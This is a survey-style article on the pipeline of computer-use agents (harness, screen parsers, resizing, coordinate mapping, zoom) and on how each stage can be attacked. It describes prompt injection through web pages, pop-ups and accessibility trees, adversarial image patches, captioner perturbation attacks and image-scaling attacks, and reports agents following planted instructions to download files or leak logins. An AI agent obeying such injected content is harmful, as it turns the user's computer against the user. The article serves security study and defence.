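# How computer-use agents turn screenshots into actions, and where each stage can be attacked

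## The loop from screenshot to action, and what an attacker can control

A computer-use agent is a program in which an AI model operates a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. Researchers also call these programs operating system (OS) agents or graphical user interface (GUI) agents. The model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes text and images as input and produces only text, so it cannot move a mouse by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, takes the screenshots, sends them to the model and carries out the commands it returns.

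According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's Claude model never connects to the computer directly. The developer's application receives each request from Claude, turns it into an action, captures the result and returns the result to Claude. To misuse the computer through the agent, an attacker therefore has to get data through a chain of separate programs, each of which accepts only certain kinds.

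### One task, followed through

Suppose a user types a request to open a sign-up page and press Submit. The harness first takes a screenshot, which is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A 1440 by 900 display produces about 3.9 million numbers, and nothing in them marks which pixels belong to the sign-up page, an advertisement or the user's wallpaper.

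Some agents then run a screen parser, software that finds the buttons, icons and text in the screenshot. It returns an image of numbered boxes to lay over the screenshot (a set-of-marks) and a written list of each boxed element's type, description and position. Each entry is a candidate, an element the model may choose, so the Submit button might be candidate 14.

Most harnesses also have to resize the screenshot, usually shrinking it, to fit the dimensions the model accepts.

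The model receives this picture and several pieces of text: the user's request, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a record of earlier steps and, if there is a parser, its list. It replies in text, typically with some reasoning about the screen, a plan and the next action. To press Submit, the model has to link the words "the Submit button" to the right place on the screen, which researchers call grounding. It can answer with a box number such as "14" if the screenshot has numbered boxes, but otherwise it has to produce coordinates.

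The next stage is action extraction, in which the harness picks an executable command out of the model's reply. Google's *Computer use*, the equivalent documentation for the Gemini models, gives the example of a structured call named "click", with two numbers for the position and a short "intent" giving the model's reason for the click. Anthropic's calls are similar. The harness converts the numbers into real screen positions where necessary and looks up the command in its action API. This is the fixed set of commands it can execute, each mapped to one operation on the computer. The harness then moves the pointer and clicks, and the sign-up page receives the click like any other.

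The harness then takes a new screenshot and the cycle starts again. If the page now shows a thank-you message, the model returns a closing sentence without a command, and the loop ends. If the button did not respond, the model returns another command. Anthropic calls this repetition without user input the "agent loop".

The model doesn't always get a new screenshot between actions. Opening the page takes a click on the address bar, some typing and the Enter key, and a Claude model can return all of these actions in one reply, usually with a request for a screenshot at the end. The harness runs the batch in order and stops at the first failure. The model doesn't see anything that appears on the screen partway through until after the batch ends.

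### The same loop in symbols

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren et al., 2025), a paper on attacking these agents through images, describes the loop as a chain of functions.

| Symbol | Stage | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Screenshot | the current screen | pixels, as whole numbers from 0 to 255 |
| g | Screen parser | s | an image of numbered boxes, and a text list of candidates |
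| q | Resizing | s with the boxes laid over it | the same picture at the model's input size |
| f | Vision-language model | text and the resized picture | text |
| a | Action mapping | text in a fixed command format | an operation on the computer |

One turn of the loop is then:

action = a( f( text, q( s with boxes ) ) )

Here "text" is the combination of the user's request, the system prompt, the record of earlier steps and the parser's list. An agent with no parser has no boxes or list, so the expression becomes a( f( text, q( s ) ) ).

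The model can write any text, but the last function, a, covers only a predefined set of commands. It is deterministic, so the same command always produces the same operation. A reply without a valid command has no effect on the computer, so an attacker who wants an action must get the model to write it in exactly the right format.

Many agents lack one or more of these stages. The loops that Anthropic and Google document have no separate parser; the model receives the screenshot and returns coordinates. Findings about one agent's parser may therefore not apply to an agent without one. Resizing is also unnecessary if the screen is already the size that the model takes. Other agents add channels that the diagram leaves out. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results of a widely used benchmark, lists whether each agent also reads the accessibility tree (the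 structured description of windows and buttons that screen readers for blind users rely on) and whether it can act by writing code. Google's sample harness returns the address of the current page along with each screenshot. Anthropic's sample request gives the model a command line and a text editor as well as the mouse.

### Terms for attacks

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The instructions can be ordinary, visible sentences on a web page.

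An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes, computed from a model's internals, that makes the model produce an output the attacker chose. It needs no legible words, and a person looking at the picture may notice nothing odd. Aichberger and colleagues use the term "malicious image patch" for a region of the screen that carries such changes to target a computer-use agent.

To compute the changes, an attacker needs white-box access, which is knowledge of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The attacker can use the weights to work out how each pixel affects the reply. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini keep their weights private, so attacking those models this way depends largely on transfer, meaning that an attack made against one model or setup also works against another.

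Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but they define success quite differently. If the attacker wants the agent to delete a file, one study might count a success when the model writes the command, another when the harness executes it, and a stricter one only when the file is gone. Readers can't compare two rates without knowing which definition each study used.

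### Who the attacker is

An attacker who controls only a region of the screen has the least control. This attacker has posted an image on social media, bought an advertisement, or made a wallpaper or PDF that the user downloaded. Aichberger and colleagues designed their method for an attacker who can change only the pixels inside one patch of the screen, and who can't access the agent's text input or control the parser and resizing that process the patch before it reaches the model. The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask for or what else will be on the screen, so the patch has to work across many requests and layouts. But this position is easy to get, since anyone with an account can post an image. A wallpaper also stays in place from one task to the next, and the agent captures it whenever no window covers it.

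An attacker who controls a whole page decides everything inside the browser window, including the text, the layout, the button labels and what the buttons do. The attacker can also change the page between screenshots in response to the agent's last action. In the sign-up example, the agent could work flawlessly and still cause harm, because the page's owner decides what Submit does. This attacker does not control the user's request, the system prompt, the rest of the desktop or the harness.

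This kind of attack has existed for as long as the public products have. Willison (2024) published the blog post *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* on the day Anthropic released the feature. An update to the post reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that one plain sentence on a web page could get the agent to download a file and launch it. Pop-ups fall somewhere between a region and a page. Aichberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues inserted deceptive pop-ups into two standard test environments. The agents clicked on them and failed their original tasks much more often as a result.

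An attacker who has compromised the harness doesn't need to fool the model. They can swap the screenshot, rewrite the user's request, replace the model's reply or simply run commands on the computer. They can also edit a to remove the limits it puts on the model's text. Preventing this is a matter of conventional computer security, and training the model to resist manipulation doesn't help. Aichberger and colleagues also mention an intermediate case, in which the attacker plants triggers in an agent's long-term memory and so corrupts something the harness stores without taking over the harness.

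Most published experiments on computer-use agents study attackers who control a region or a page. A stranger can get either kind of control without breaking into anything. These are also the cases where it matters that the agent decides what to do from screenshots of other people's content.

### From 2024 to late 2026

Anthropic opened computer use to developers on 22 October 2024, with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users had to supply the computer themselves, and Anthropic published a ready-made Linux container they could use. Willison considered the ability to give screen coordinates the important advance. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably identify a point in a screenshot, so they could not tell a harness where to click. In Willison's first trials, the agent compiled and ran small C programs easily but did badly on a Sudoku.

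Anthropic warned from the start that the model would sometimes follow instructions in web pages or images over those of its user. It has since trained its models to resist such instructions and added classifiers that scan screenshots for them, but two years later its current documentation still repeats the warning in nearly the same words.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the standard test for computer-use agents. It has 369 tasks in real applications, and a script checks the state of the computer at the end of each one. In the 2024 paper, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 14.9% working from screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab released a corrected version of its benchmark, announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). In the first results,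 OpenAI's dedicated computer-use model scored 31.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9%, both with a limit of 50 steps.

Since then computer use has moved from special models into general ones. Google used to require a separate Gemini 2.5 model for it (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer*). In June 2026 the company made it a built-in tool of Gemini 3.5 Flash (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*), and its documentation now covers Gemini 4 too. Anthropic's documentation lists ten Claude models for its current version of the tool, from the large Fable 5.1 to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use in the company's newest models. On 19 November 2026 Levytam (2026), in *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You*, reported that Google was also rolling out computer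 use to consumers with paid subscriptions. The agent works across their files, desktop apps and websites in a background window.

Four of the scores below come from the official OSWorld-Verified board as of 7 August 2026. The other two are the companies' own figures. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, traces the Qwen score to Alibaba's launch table, and R&D World (2026) takes the GPT-5.5 score from OpenAI's launch materials.

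| System | Developer | OSWorld-Verified | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Intelligence Indeed | 90.2% | official board |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 86.1% | developer |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 86.0% | official board |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 83.4% | official board |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 80.7% | official board |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 78.7% | developer |

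The top-ranked system is a framework built around models and can act by writing code, while the other three on the official board used only the graphical interface. Small gaps in the table mean little. Each of the four official scores comes from a single run, and Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5 was 85.0%. All six scores are above the 72.36% that people scored on the original tasks, though the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected some of those tasks.

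Benchmark scoring can also be wrong. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, mostly because the checking script had rejected a valid solution. These errors make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld may instead overstate agents' ability, because it checks only the end state. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) graded Claude Opus 5 on more than 2,800 intermediate goals, and it scored 75.7%, against 83.4% on OSWorld, though the gap may only reflect a stricter standard.

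The main causes of failure have also changed. In 2024, Xie and colleagues mainly blamed poor grounding, along with a lack of knowledge about how the applications work. In Qian's audit, more of the genuine failures came from bad planning and not checking results than from misplaced clicks and other execution errors.

With scores on the old test near the maximum, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. It has 108 tasks, and the research group Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person at about 1.6 hours per task. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page shows Claude Opus 5 meeting 77.67% of the checkpoints in an average task but completing only 44.33% of the tasks in full. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% for that model, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev lists that figure as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. It also lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial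 score of 77.9% and a full-completion rate of 41.7%, on tasks that Anthropic had modified.

An agent takes more than 250 steps on an average OSWorld 2.0 task. On the original OSWorld leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps to 62.9% with a limit of 100. But longer runs also produce more screenshots, and any screenshot taken on the open web can put a stranger's post, advertisement or page into the model's input.

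## Screen parsers and numbered marks

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V could describe a picture in detail but could rarely give accurate coordinates for anything in it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, worked around this without changing the model. They ran segmentation models, which divide an image into regions such as a laptop or a lamp, and printed a number on each region. When asked for the laptop on the right, GPT-4V could answer "9", and ordinary software could look up which pixels region 9 covered.

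Yang and colleagues say a mark must be "speakable", meaning that the model can recognise it and write it in a reply. Numbers and letters are speakable, unlike the red circles and highlights used in earlier work. A number placed in the middle of a large region can land on a small object in front of it. To avoid this, their algorithm processes regions from smallest to largest. It removes from each region any area that smaller ones already cover, then prints the number at the remaining point furthest from any edge.

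These first tests used photographs and video. On a computer screen, the regions that matter are buttons, links and text fields, and an agent needs a way to find them.

### Where the candidates come from

A screen parser finds interface elements from the pixels alone. It works on any program that can draw a window, but it has to infer what each element is and can be wrong.

A web agent can instead take its candidates from the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on a page, or from the accessibility tree. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) prints such a tree for a discussion forum, in which element 135 is a search box named "Search query" and element 149 is a link named "Sign up". These names come straight from the software that drew the page, so no model has to guess them, but whoever wrote the page also wrote the names. Reading a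 tree can also be slow. *Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, reports that querying the Windows equivalent took from a few seconds to several minutes. An agent can also combine a tree with the screenshot by drawing numbered boxes at the positions the tree supplies.

An agent with no candidate list has to predict pixel coordinates itself. For example, a prompt printed in *UI-E2I-Synth* (2025) gives the model only the screenshot and asks for one line of Python code containing the coordinates.

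Whether a model needs a candidate list depends mostly on its training. According to *What Limits Virtual Agent Application?* (2025), models trained on interfaces can work from screenshots alone, while general-purpose models benefit a lot from the accessibility tree. Anthropic's and Google's computer-use models work without a list. Microsoft Research's *WEF 2025 Leave Behind OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (2025) recommends the company's OmniParser to people who need an agent but lack the resources to fine-tune a model.

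Candidate lists are still in use. Microsoft lists several of its own and other companies' agent systems as users of OmniParser. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the phone frameworks MobileRun and Mobile-Use rely primarily on Android's accessibility tree and secondarily on screenshots. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes a screenshot plus a candidate list as the typical input of a modern web agent.

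### Inside OmniParser

*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a parser built from several small models that processes a screenshot in five steps.

1. A detection network draws a box around everything that looks clickable. Lu and colleagues trained it on about 67,000 screenshots of popular web pages, using the DOM to supply the correct boxes.
2. An optical character recognition (OCR) module finds the text on the screen and transcribes it. The parser merges these text boxes with the boxes from the first step and drops any that overlap by more than 90%.
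3. A captioning model receives each icon as a small cropped picture and writes a short description of what it does. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned an existing captioner, BLIP-2, on 7,185 icons that GPT-4o had described. Before this, the captioner described a settings icon as a picture of a gear wheel; afterwards it wrote "Settings".
4. The parser draws the boxes over the screenshot and prints a number beside each, placed so as to cover as little of the other boxes as possible.
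5. It writes out the list of elements as text, which goes into the model's prompt along with the marked picture.

Aichberger and colleagues show part of such a list for a browser open on the social network Bluesky. The full list has 62 entries.

| Description | Type | Number | Position across | Position down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InPrivate | text | 0 | 2–5% | 1–2% |
| Bluesky | text | 2 | 15–18% | 1–2% |
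| Calendar | icon | 59 | 71–74% | 95–100% |
| a search function | icon | 60 | 29–30% | 96–99% |
| Redo | icon | 61 | 3–6% | 3–6% |

The parser gives each position as fractions of the screen's width and height, shown here as percentages. If the model chooses number 60, the harness moves the pointer to the centre of that box, which is 29.5% of the way across and 97.5% of the way down. On a 1440 by 900 display, that is roughly pixel (425, 878). The text entries are transcriptions, but the icon entries are a model's guesses. Number 61 is about where a browser has its reload button, so the label "Redo" is probably wrong.

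The written list helps the model identify the right element. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V 112 tasks in which it only had to give the number marking a described element. It got 70.5% right from the marked picture alone and 93.8% with the list added. On screens with more than 40 boxes, the gain was larger, from 62% to 90%. On ScreenSpot, a test of finding elements on phone, desktop and web screens, GPT-4V scored 16.2% by itself and 73.0% with OmniParser.

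A second version followed in February 2025, with a smaller captioner and 60% less delay. Microsoft puts its average time at 0.6 seconds per screenshot on a data-centre graphics chip. *OmniParser V2* (Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues) reports that the parser raised GPT-4o's score from 0.8 to 39.6 on ScreenSpot Pro, which has high-resolution screens and tiny icons. All these gains are for models that could barely find the right spot on a screen without help, so they are little evidence of what a parser would add to a model that already does this well.

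### OmniParser compared with GroundingDINO and Tesseract

Windows Agent Arena also offers a baseline parser that combines two general-purpose tools: GroundingDINO, an object detector that isn't limited to a fixed set of categories, and Tesseract, an OCR program. In a browser, the parser also adds elements from the DOM. It has no equivalent of OmniParser's icon captioner. The benchmark's standard prompt includes a warning that icons arrive without descriptions and an instruction for the model to fill them in.

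Bonatti and colleagues ran the same agent with each parser, with and without the extra elements from the Windows accessibility tree. The table gives the share of the 154 tasks the agent completed. A person completed 74.5%.

| Parser | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | GPT-4V with Windows tree | GPT-4o with Windows tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO, Tesseract and DOM | 8.6% | 5.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| OmniParser | 12.5% | 9.4% | 19.5% | 8.6% |

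OmniParser scored higher than the baseline in three of the four comparisons, but by small margins. The difference between 8.6% and 12.5% is six tasks. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini and no Windows tree, the baseline scored higher, 7.2% to 2.7%. OmniParser was also much slower on the benchmark's machines, which had no graphics chips. With GPT-4V and no Windows tree, a full run took a median of 82 minutes, compared with 15 for the baseline.

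The ScreenSpot results suggest that the descriptions matter more than the choice of detector. When Lu and colleagues replaced their own detector with GroundingDINO and kept the descriptions, the score fell from 73.0% to 68.7%. When they removed the descriptions as well, it fell to 58.4%. Bonatti and colleagues also credit the icon captions for most of OmniParser's advantage. The captioner is also the part that researchers have attacked most directly.

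### How a parser gets in an attacker's way

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation in many small rounds, each time changing the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the chosen output more likely. This requires every step between the pixels and the output to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the input produces a small, calculable change in the output. A parser as a whole is not differentiable, because it returns a set of boxes and a string of words. A slight change to one pixel usually alters neither, but it can push a score across a threshold and make a box appear or vanish.

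Aichberger and colleagues got around this by running the parser first, treating its boxes and list as fixed, and then optimising their patch on the marked screenshot. This works only under two conditions. No box may cross the patch, because the parser would draw that box over part of the attacker's pattern. The finished patch must also leave the parser's output unchanged, or the model will receive a different picture and list from the ones the attacker planned for.

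On a desktop background, the researchers could put the patch where OmniParser drew no boxes. A social media site decides where a posted image appears, so there they had to change the image whenever OmniParser drew a box on it. They also prepared a fallback that would return to an earlier version of the patch if the parser started marking it, but they never needed it, probably because the pixel changes were so small. The parser limits which images an attacker can use, but it doesn't seem to make computing the patch much harder.

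Numbering causes a different problem for attackers, because an element's number can change. Getting the model to answer "14" helps only if 14 is the attacker's element, and a new advertisement or a reordered list of products can give that number to something else. Aichberger and colleagues' parser found 18 elements on the desktop and 62 on the social media page. An attacker can design the image to cope with such changes, as Han and colleagues did, or avoid numbers altogether. Aichberger and colleagues' patches make the model write commands that open a program and type into it, which need no box number. The patches sometimes worked even with the GroundingDINO and Tesseract parser, which the researchers had not used to compute them.

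### What a parser exposes

An OCR module transcribes any text on the screen, including text in advertisements, and the parser copies it into the prompt as the description of a candidate element. An attacker who controls only pixels on the screen can therefore insert words into the model's text input, alongside the user's request.

If an agent reads the accessibility tree, an attacker's words don't have to be visible on the screen. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) computed trigger strings and placed them in a page's HTML. The strings reached an agent running on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 through the tree and made it hand over login details or click on advertisements. Deivasigamani and colleagues tested nine ways of planting instructions for phone agents. In one, an app showed the user harmless content and exposed an extra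 instruction only in the accessibility tree.

In eight of the nine, an attack counted as successful only if the agent looked up the phone's build number in the settings and reported it. Pooled across all the attacks each framework faced, the success rate ranged from 15.0% for Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6 35B to 82.2% for MobileRun with Gemma 4 31B. Most of the planted text was in ordinary places such as notes, calendar entries and notifications, so these rates don't isolate the effect of hiding it. One advantage of parsers that work purely from pixels is that text that exists only in the tree can't get through them.

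Descriptions can also be false. OmniParser's captioner receives each icon without its surroundings, and Lu and colleagues report that it mistook a three-dot "More information" button for a loading indicator. That error happened without an attack, but an attacker might cause a similar one just by drawing one icon to resemble another, without access to any model's weights.

The parser can also miss an element or box it badly. In one Windows Agent Arena task, the parser didn't list the font-size slider. The agent correctly planned to move the slider, but failed after several tries. In another case, OmniParser drew one large box around a block of text that contained the link "MORE", so a click on the centre of the box missed the link.

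A model can choose the wrong mark even when the list of elements is correct. Lu and colleagues describe GPT-4V picking the wrong number on a screen with seven alarms, each with the same button to enable it. Bonatti and colleagues saw an agent write that it would move to the red colour and then choose number 59, which was yellow. Yang and colleagues warned in 2023 that numbers make poor marks on a picture already full of numbers, and the Windows Agent Arena prompt includes an instruction not to confuse its marks with the numbers on PowerPoint thumbnails. An attacker could presumably add confusing numbers to a screen. *LoginTrap* (2026) lists marked interface regions among the places where earlier researchers had put deceptive content.

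### Attacking the captioner

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of how a component that processes input before the model can mislead it. The experiments use VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum. The usual agent there has a separate captioner, which describes the images on a page and passes the descriptions to the main model as text.

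The attacker in this study is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can change only their own listing. Wu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks, each with a user's goal and a conflicting goal for the attacker. Some of the attacker's goals are to make the agent believe something false, such as the wrong colour or price for a product. Others are to make it do something, such as put the product in the cart or leave a comment. A script checks the final state of the site and the agent's answer, and counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal was met. The agent always starts on the page with the attacker's content, so the success rates apply to agents that have already encountered it.

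For the main attack, Wu and colleagues used the captioner's public weights. Given an image x and a text z that the attacker wants as its caption, they looked for a change δ that solves

maximise log π( z | x + δ ), with no entry of δ larger than 16/256

where π is the probability that the captioner assigns to the text. The limit means that no colour value moves by more than 16 steps out of 256, which is hard to notice, and the image fills less than 5% of the page. The parser as a whole may not be differentiable, but a captioner by itself is an ordinary neural network, and the calculation goes through.

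They also tried an attack on agents with no open component. The attacker changes the image until four versions of CLIP, a public model that scores how well an image matches a text, all match it to the false description. The attacker hopes the effect transfers to the private model. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the main model.

| Agent | What the attacker changes | Captions with the attacker's content | Attack success rate |
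|---|---|---|---|
| Separate open captioner | one image | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o writes its own captions | one image | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | one image | none to attack | 10% |
| Text injection | text of one listing | not applicable | 40% |

The attacker had almost complete control of the captioner, which produced whole instructions that no normal caption would contain. GPT-4o received these instructions as text, but the attack succeeded in only about a third of cases, compared with 67% for the older GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

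Simple defences hardly helped. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to prioritise the images over their descriptions and ignore planted instructions made no difference. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text first lowered the attack success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. Having GPT-4o caption every image separately, and using its caption whenever it disagreed with the captioner's, cut the rate to nearly zero. But 70% of the pages had more than ten images, so this requires many extra calls. An attacker who knows about the check can also target GPT-4o's own captions, 38% of which carried the attacker's content in the CLIP experiment.

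Wu and colleagues attacked a captioner for images such as product photos, not OmniParser's icon captioner. Microsoft has published the icon captioner's weights too, so a similar attack may well work on it, but none of these studies tested one.

### Does removing the parser remove the risk?

In Wu and colleagues' table, attack success falls from 31% with a separate captioner to 10% with no captions. That drop may overstate the protection gained by removing the captioner, because the attacker also loses white-box access and has to rely on transfer from CLIP, a weaker method. Against an agent whose main model has open weights, the attacker could skip the captioner and compute the perturbation on that model directly, as Aichberger and colleagues did. Without a parser, the attacker would also have no boxes to avoid.

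The 10% also depends on the page's layout. In a separate test on artificial screens, Wu and colleagues asked the model to pick the image that matched the attacker's false caption. The CLIP attack succeeded 13% of the time when the image was small and accurate text accompanied it. With an image that took up more of the screen, the rate was 38%, and without the accurate text 55%. They conclude that phone apps, where one picture can fill much of the display, may be more vulnerable.

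Visible pop-ups can deceive an agent that uses no screen parser, and the attacker doesn't need access to any model's weights. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested pop-ups on 50 easy OSWorld tasks and measured how often agents clicked on one when it was on the screen. Across five models, the rate was 80% to 100% for agents with only a screenshot and 89% to 95% for agents with numbered marks and the accessibility tree. Four of the five models clicked slightly more often with only the screenshot.

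Those pop-ups contained a summary of the user's request and the exact coordinates to click, which a real attacker would rarely know. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried vaguer versions on GPT-4-Turbo, and this time the marks made a difference, though not always in the same direction. The screenshot-only agent clicked a fake virus alert 90.0% of the time. The agent with marks clicked it 58.3% of the time, possibly because it also received the alert as text and its safety training applied. When the pop-up just said to click "here", the screenshot-only agent clicked 11.3% of the time and the agent with marks 72.8%.

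That 11.3% is the study's best result for an agent without a parser, but it probably no longer holds. The agent did well because it couldn't locate "here" on the screen, not because it detected the attack. The agent with numbered marks could locate it because the pop-up already had a number. Current models can find buttons in plain screenshots without a parser, so they should be able to find a pop-up too.

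## Resizing the screenshot

A model can only click a button that it can make out in the picture it receives, and that picture is often smaller than the screen. Vision-language models cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a token, the unit in which companies measure and charge for input. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to sending images, gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture costs

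tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. At full size, a screenshot of a 4K display (3840 by 2160 pixels) would cost 138 × 78 = 10,764 tokens. Agents take hundreds of screenshots on long tasks, and each one stays in the conversation unless something removes it. Most providers therefore limit how large a picture can be.

### Size limits

Either the harness shrinks the screenshot before sending it, or the provider's servers shrink it on arrival. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 megapixels in total for the Claude 4.6 family, and 2,576 pixels and 3.75 megapixels for Opus 4.7. If a screenshot exceeds either limit for the model, the servers shrink it without notifying the harness.

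Every Claude model since Opus 4.7 has the larger limits, though Anthropic now states the total as 4,784 patches. With the August 2026 version of the computer-use tool, Anthropic's servers now reject oversized screenshots with an error, so the harness has to shrink them first.

OpenAI lets developers avoid shrinking almost entirely. OpenAI says the "original" setting on GPT-6 Astra keeps a picture at full size unless one side is longer than 65,535 pixels. OpenAI's servers reject any picture that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32×32 pixels, but a 4K screenshot needs only 8,160. OpenAI recommends "original" for computer use and advises against "high" and "low", which shrink the picture more. For developers who find full size too expensive, it reports good results with desktops of 1440×900 and 1600×900.

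According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the company's Nova models can enlarge an image as well as shrink it. They first match the image to the closest aspect ratio on a fixed list, which doesn't include the usual 16:9 screen shape.

The table shows what happens to a 4K screenshot, and to a 16-pixel checkbox on it, under four of these limits.

| Model and setting | Limit | Screenshot becomes | Checkbox becomes |
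|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 family | 1,568 px, 1.15 megapixels | 1429×804 | 6 px |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later | 2,576 px, about 3.75 megapixels | 2576×1449 | 11 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 65,535 px, 30,000 patches | 3840×2160 | 16 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512×512 px | 512×288 | 2 px |

The first row follows from the formula in Anthropic's best-practice guide. The screen's aspect ratio is 16:9, so the largest picture within 1.15 megapixels is √(1,150,000 ÷ (16/9)), or about 804 pixels, high and 1429 wide. The servers' own rule counts patches instead of pixels and gives a slightly larger picture, 1456×819. At 1429×804, each pixel in the picture covers about seven on the screen, and each patch covers a 75-pixel square of the screen, so the checkbox fills only a small part of one token.

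Anthropic says that Claude reliably clicks buttons, input fields and menu items at any of the recommended sizes, but is less accurate with checkboxes, dropdown arrows and system tray icons. It recommends starting at 1280×720 for the 4.6 family and 1920×1080 for Opus 4.7. Screenshots smaller than 960×540 lose too much detail.

### Mapping the click back

Claude gives coordinates in the pixels of the picture it received. If the harness has shrunk the screenshot, it has to convert them before it clicks:

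screen x = picture x × (screen width ÷ picture width)

and the same for height. Suppose the screen is 1920×1080, the harness has shrunk the screenshot to 1429×804, and the model asks for a click at (1000, 500). The right place on the screen is 1000 × 1920/1429 across and 500 × 1080/804 down, or about (1343, 671). A harness that forgets to convert clicks at (1000, 500) instead, which is 343 pixels too far left and 171 too high. The model may have identified the button perfectly and the click still lands on something else, which can be a security problem as well as a nuisance.

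The error always shifts clicks towards the top left corner, where both coordinate systems start, and it grows with distance from that corner. At (100, 100) it is only 34 pixels on each axis, so a developer who tests the agent on a menu in the top left might miss it. Apple's Retina displays can cause the opposite error. macOS captures them at twice the resolution it uses for mouse positions, so if the harness doesn't halve the coordinates, its clicks land too far down and to the right.

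Silent shrinking by the provider is harder to notice because the harness gets no signal that the coordinates need converting. Anthropic calls this the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. A developer who knows about the shrinking can still miscalculate the new size. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a 1920×1080 screenshot, which the servers shrink to 1456×819 for models with the smaller limits. A developer who looks only at the 1,568-pixel limit would expect 1568×882. If the model returns a click at (1000, 500), that mistake puts the pointer 94 pixels too far left and 47 too high. Developers can now set an option that makes the servers return an error instead of shrinking a picture. The option also catches screenshots that become too large when a working agent switches to a model with smaller limits.

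Google avoids the problem by having Gemini give positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the shape of the screen. In Google's example, the model returns (450, 120), which is pixel (648, 108) on a 1440×900 screen. The harness uses only the screen size to convert the position, so the conversion still works if the screenshot is shrunk on the way. One grid step on a 4K screen is 3.8 pixels across and 2.2 down, which is a little coarse but still small compared with a 16-pixel checkbox.

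### Zoom

Claude can also use the zoom command to specify a rectangle in the screenshot, and the harness captures that part of the display again at full resolution. In one of Anthropic's examples, the rectangle runs from (100, 200) to (400, 350). If the harness has shrunk a 4K screen to 1429×804, this covers about 806 by 403 real pixels. That fits within the usual screenshot size without shrinking, so a 16-pixel checkbox is 16 pixels wide again. The harness would still have to shrink a rectangle wider than about 37% of the screen, because a zoomed picture can't be larger than the usual screenshot.

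Click coordinates still refer to the full screenshot after the model zooms in. A checkbox in the middle of that zoomed picture is at about (403, 201) in the picture, but the model has to ask for a click at (250, 275), the checkbox's position in the full screenshot. Zoom used to be off by default, but the August 2026 tool turns it on.

Zoom can help an attacker because text too small to read in the shrunken screenshot becomes legible when the model zooms in, so planted instructions could be tiny. But zoom also gives the model a second version of the same pixels at a different scale, which could expose an image designed to work at only one scale. This check is unreliable because the model zooms in to read something small, not to look for attacks.

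### How a picture can change when it shrinks

The choice of resizing algorithm can matter a lot for security, although Anthropic found that several common ones made no difference to click accuracy and told developers to use whichever was convenient.

In an image-scaling attack, a picture looks harmless at full size but shows something else once software has shrunk it. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) traces the idea to Xiao and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that standard resizing functions could turn one image into another, and used this to fool image classifiers, including commercial cloud services. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues used signal processing theory to analyse the cause. At the time, attackers usually aimed to make a classifier mislabel an object. Now that models follow written instructions, an attacker can hide an instruction in the image instead.

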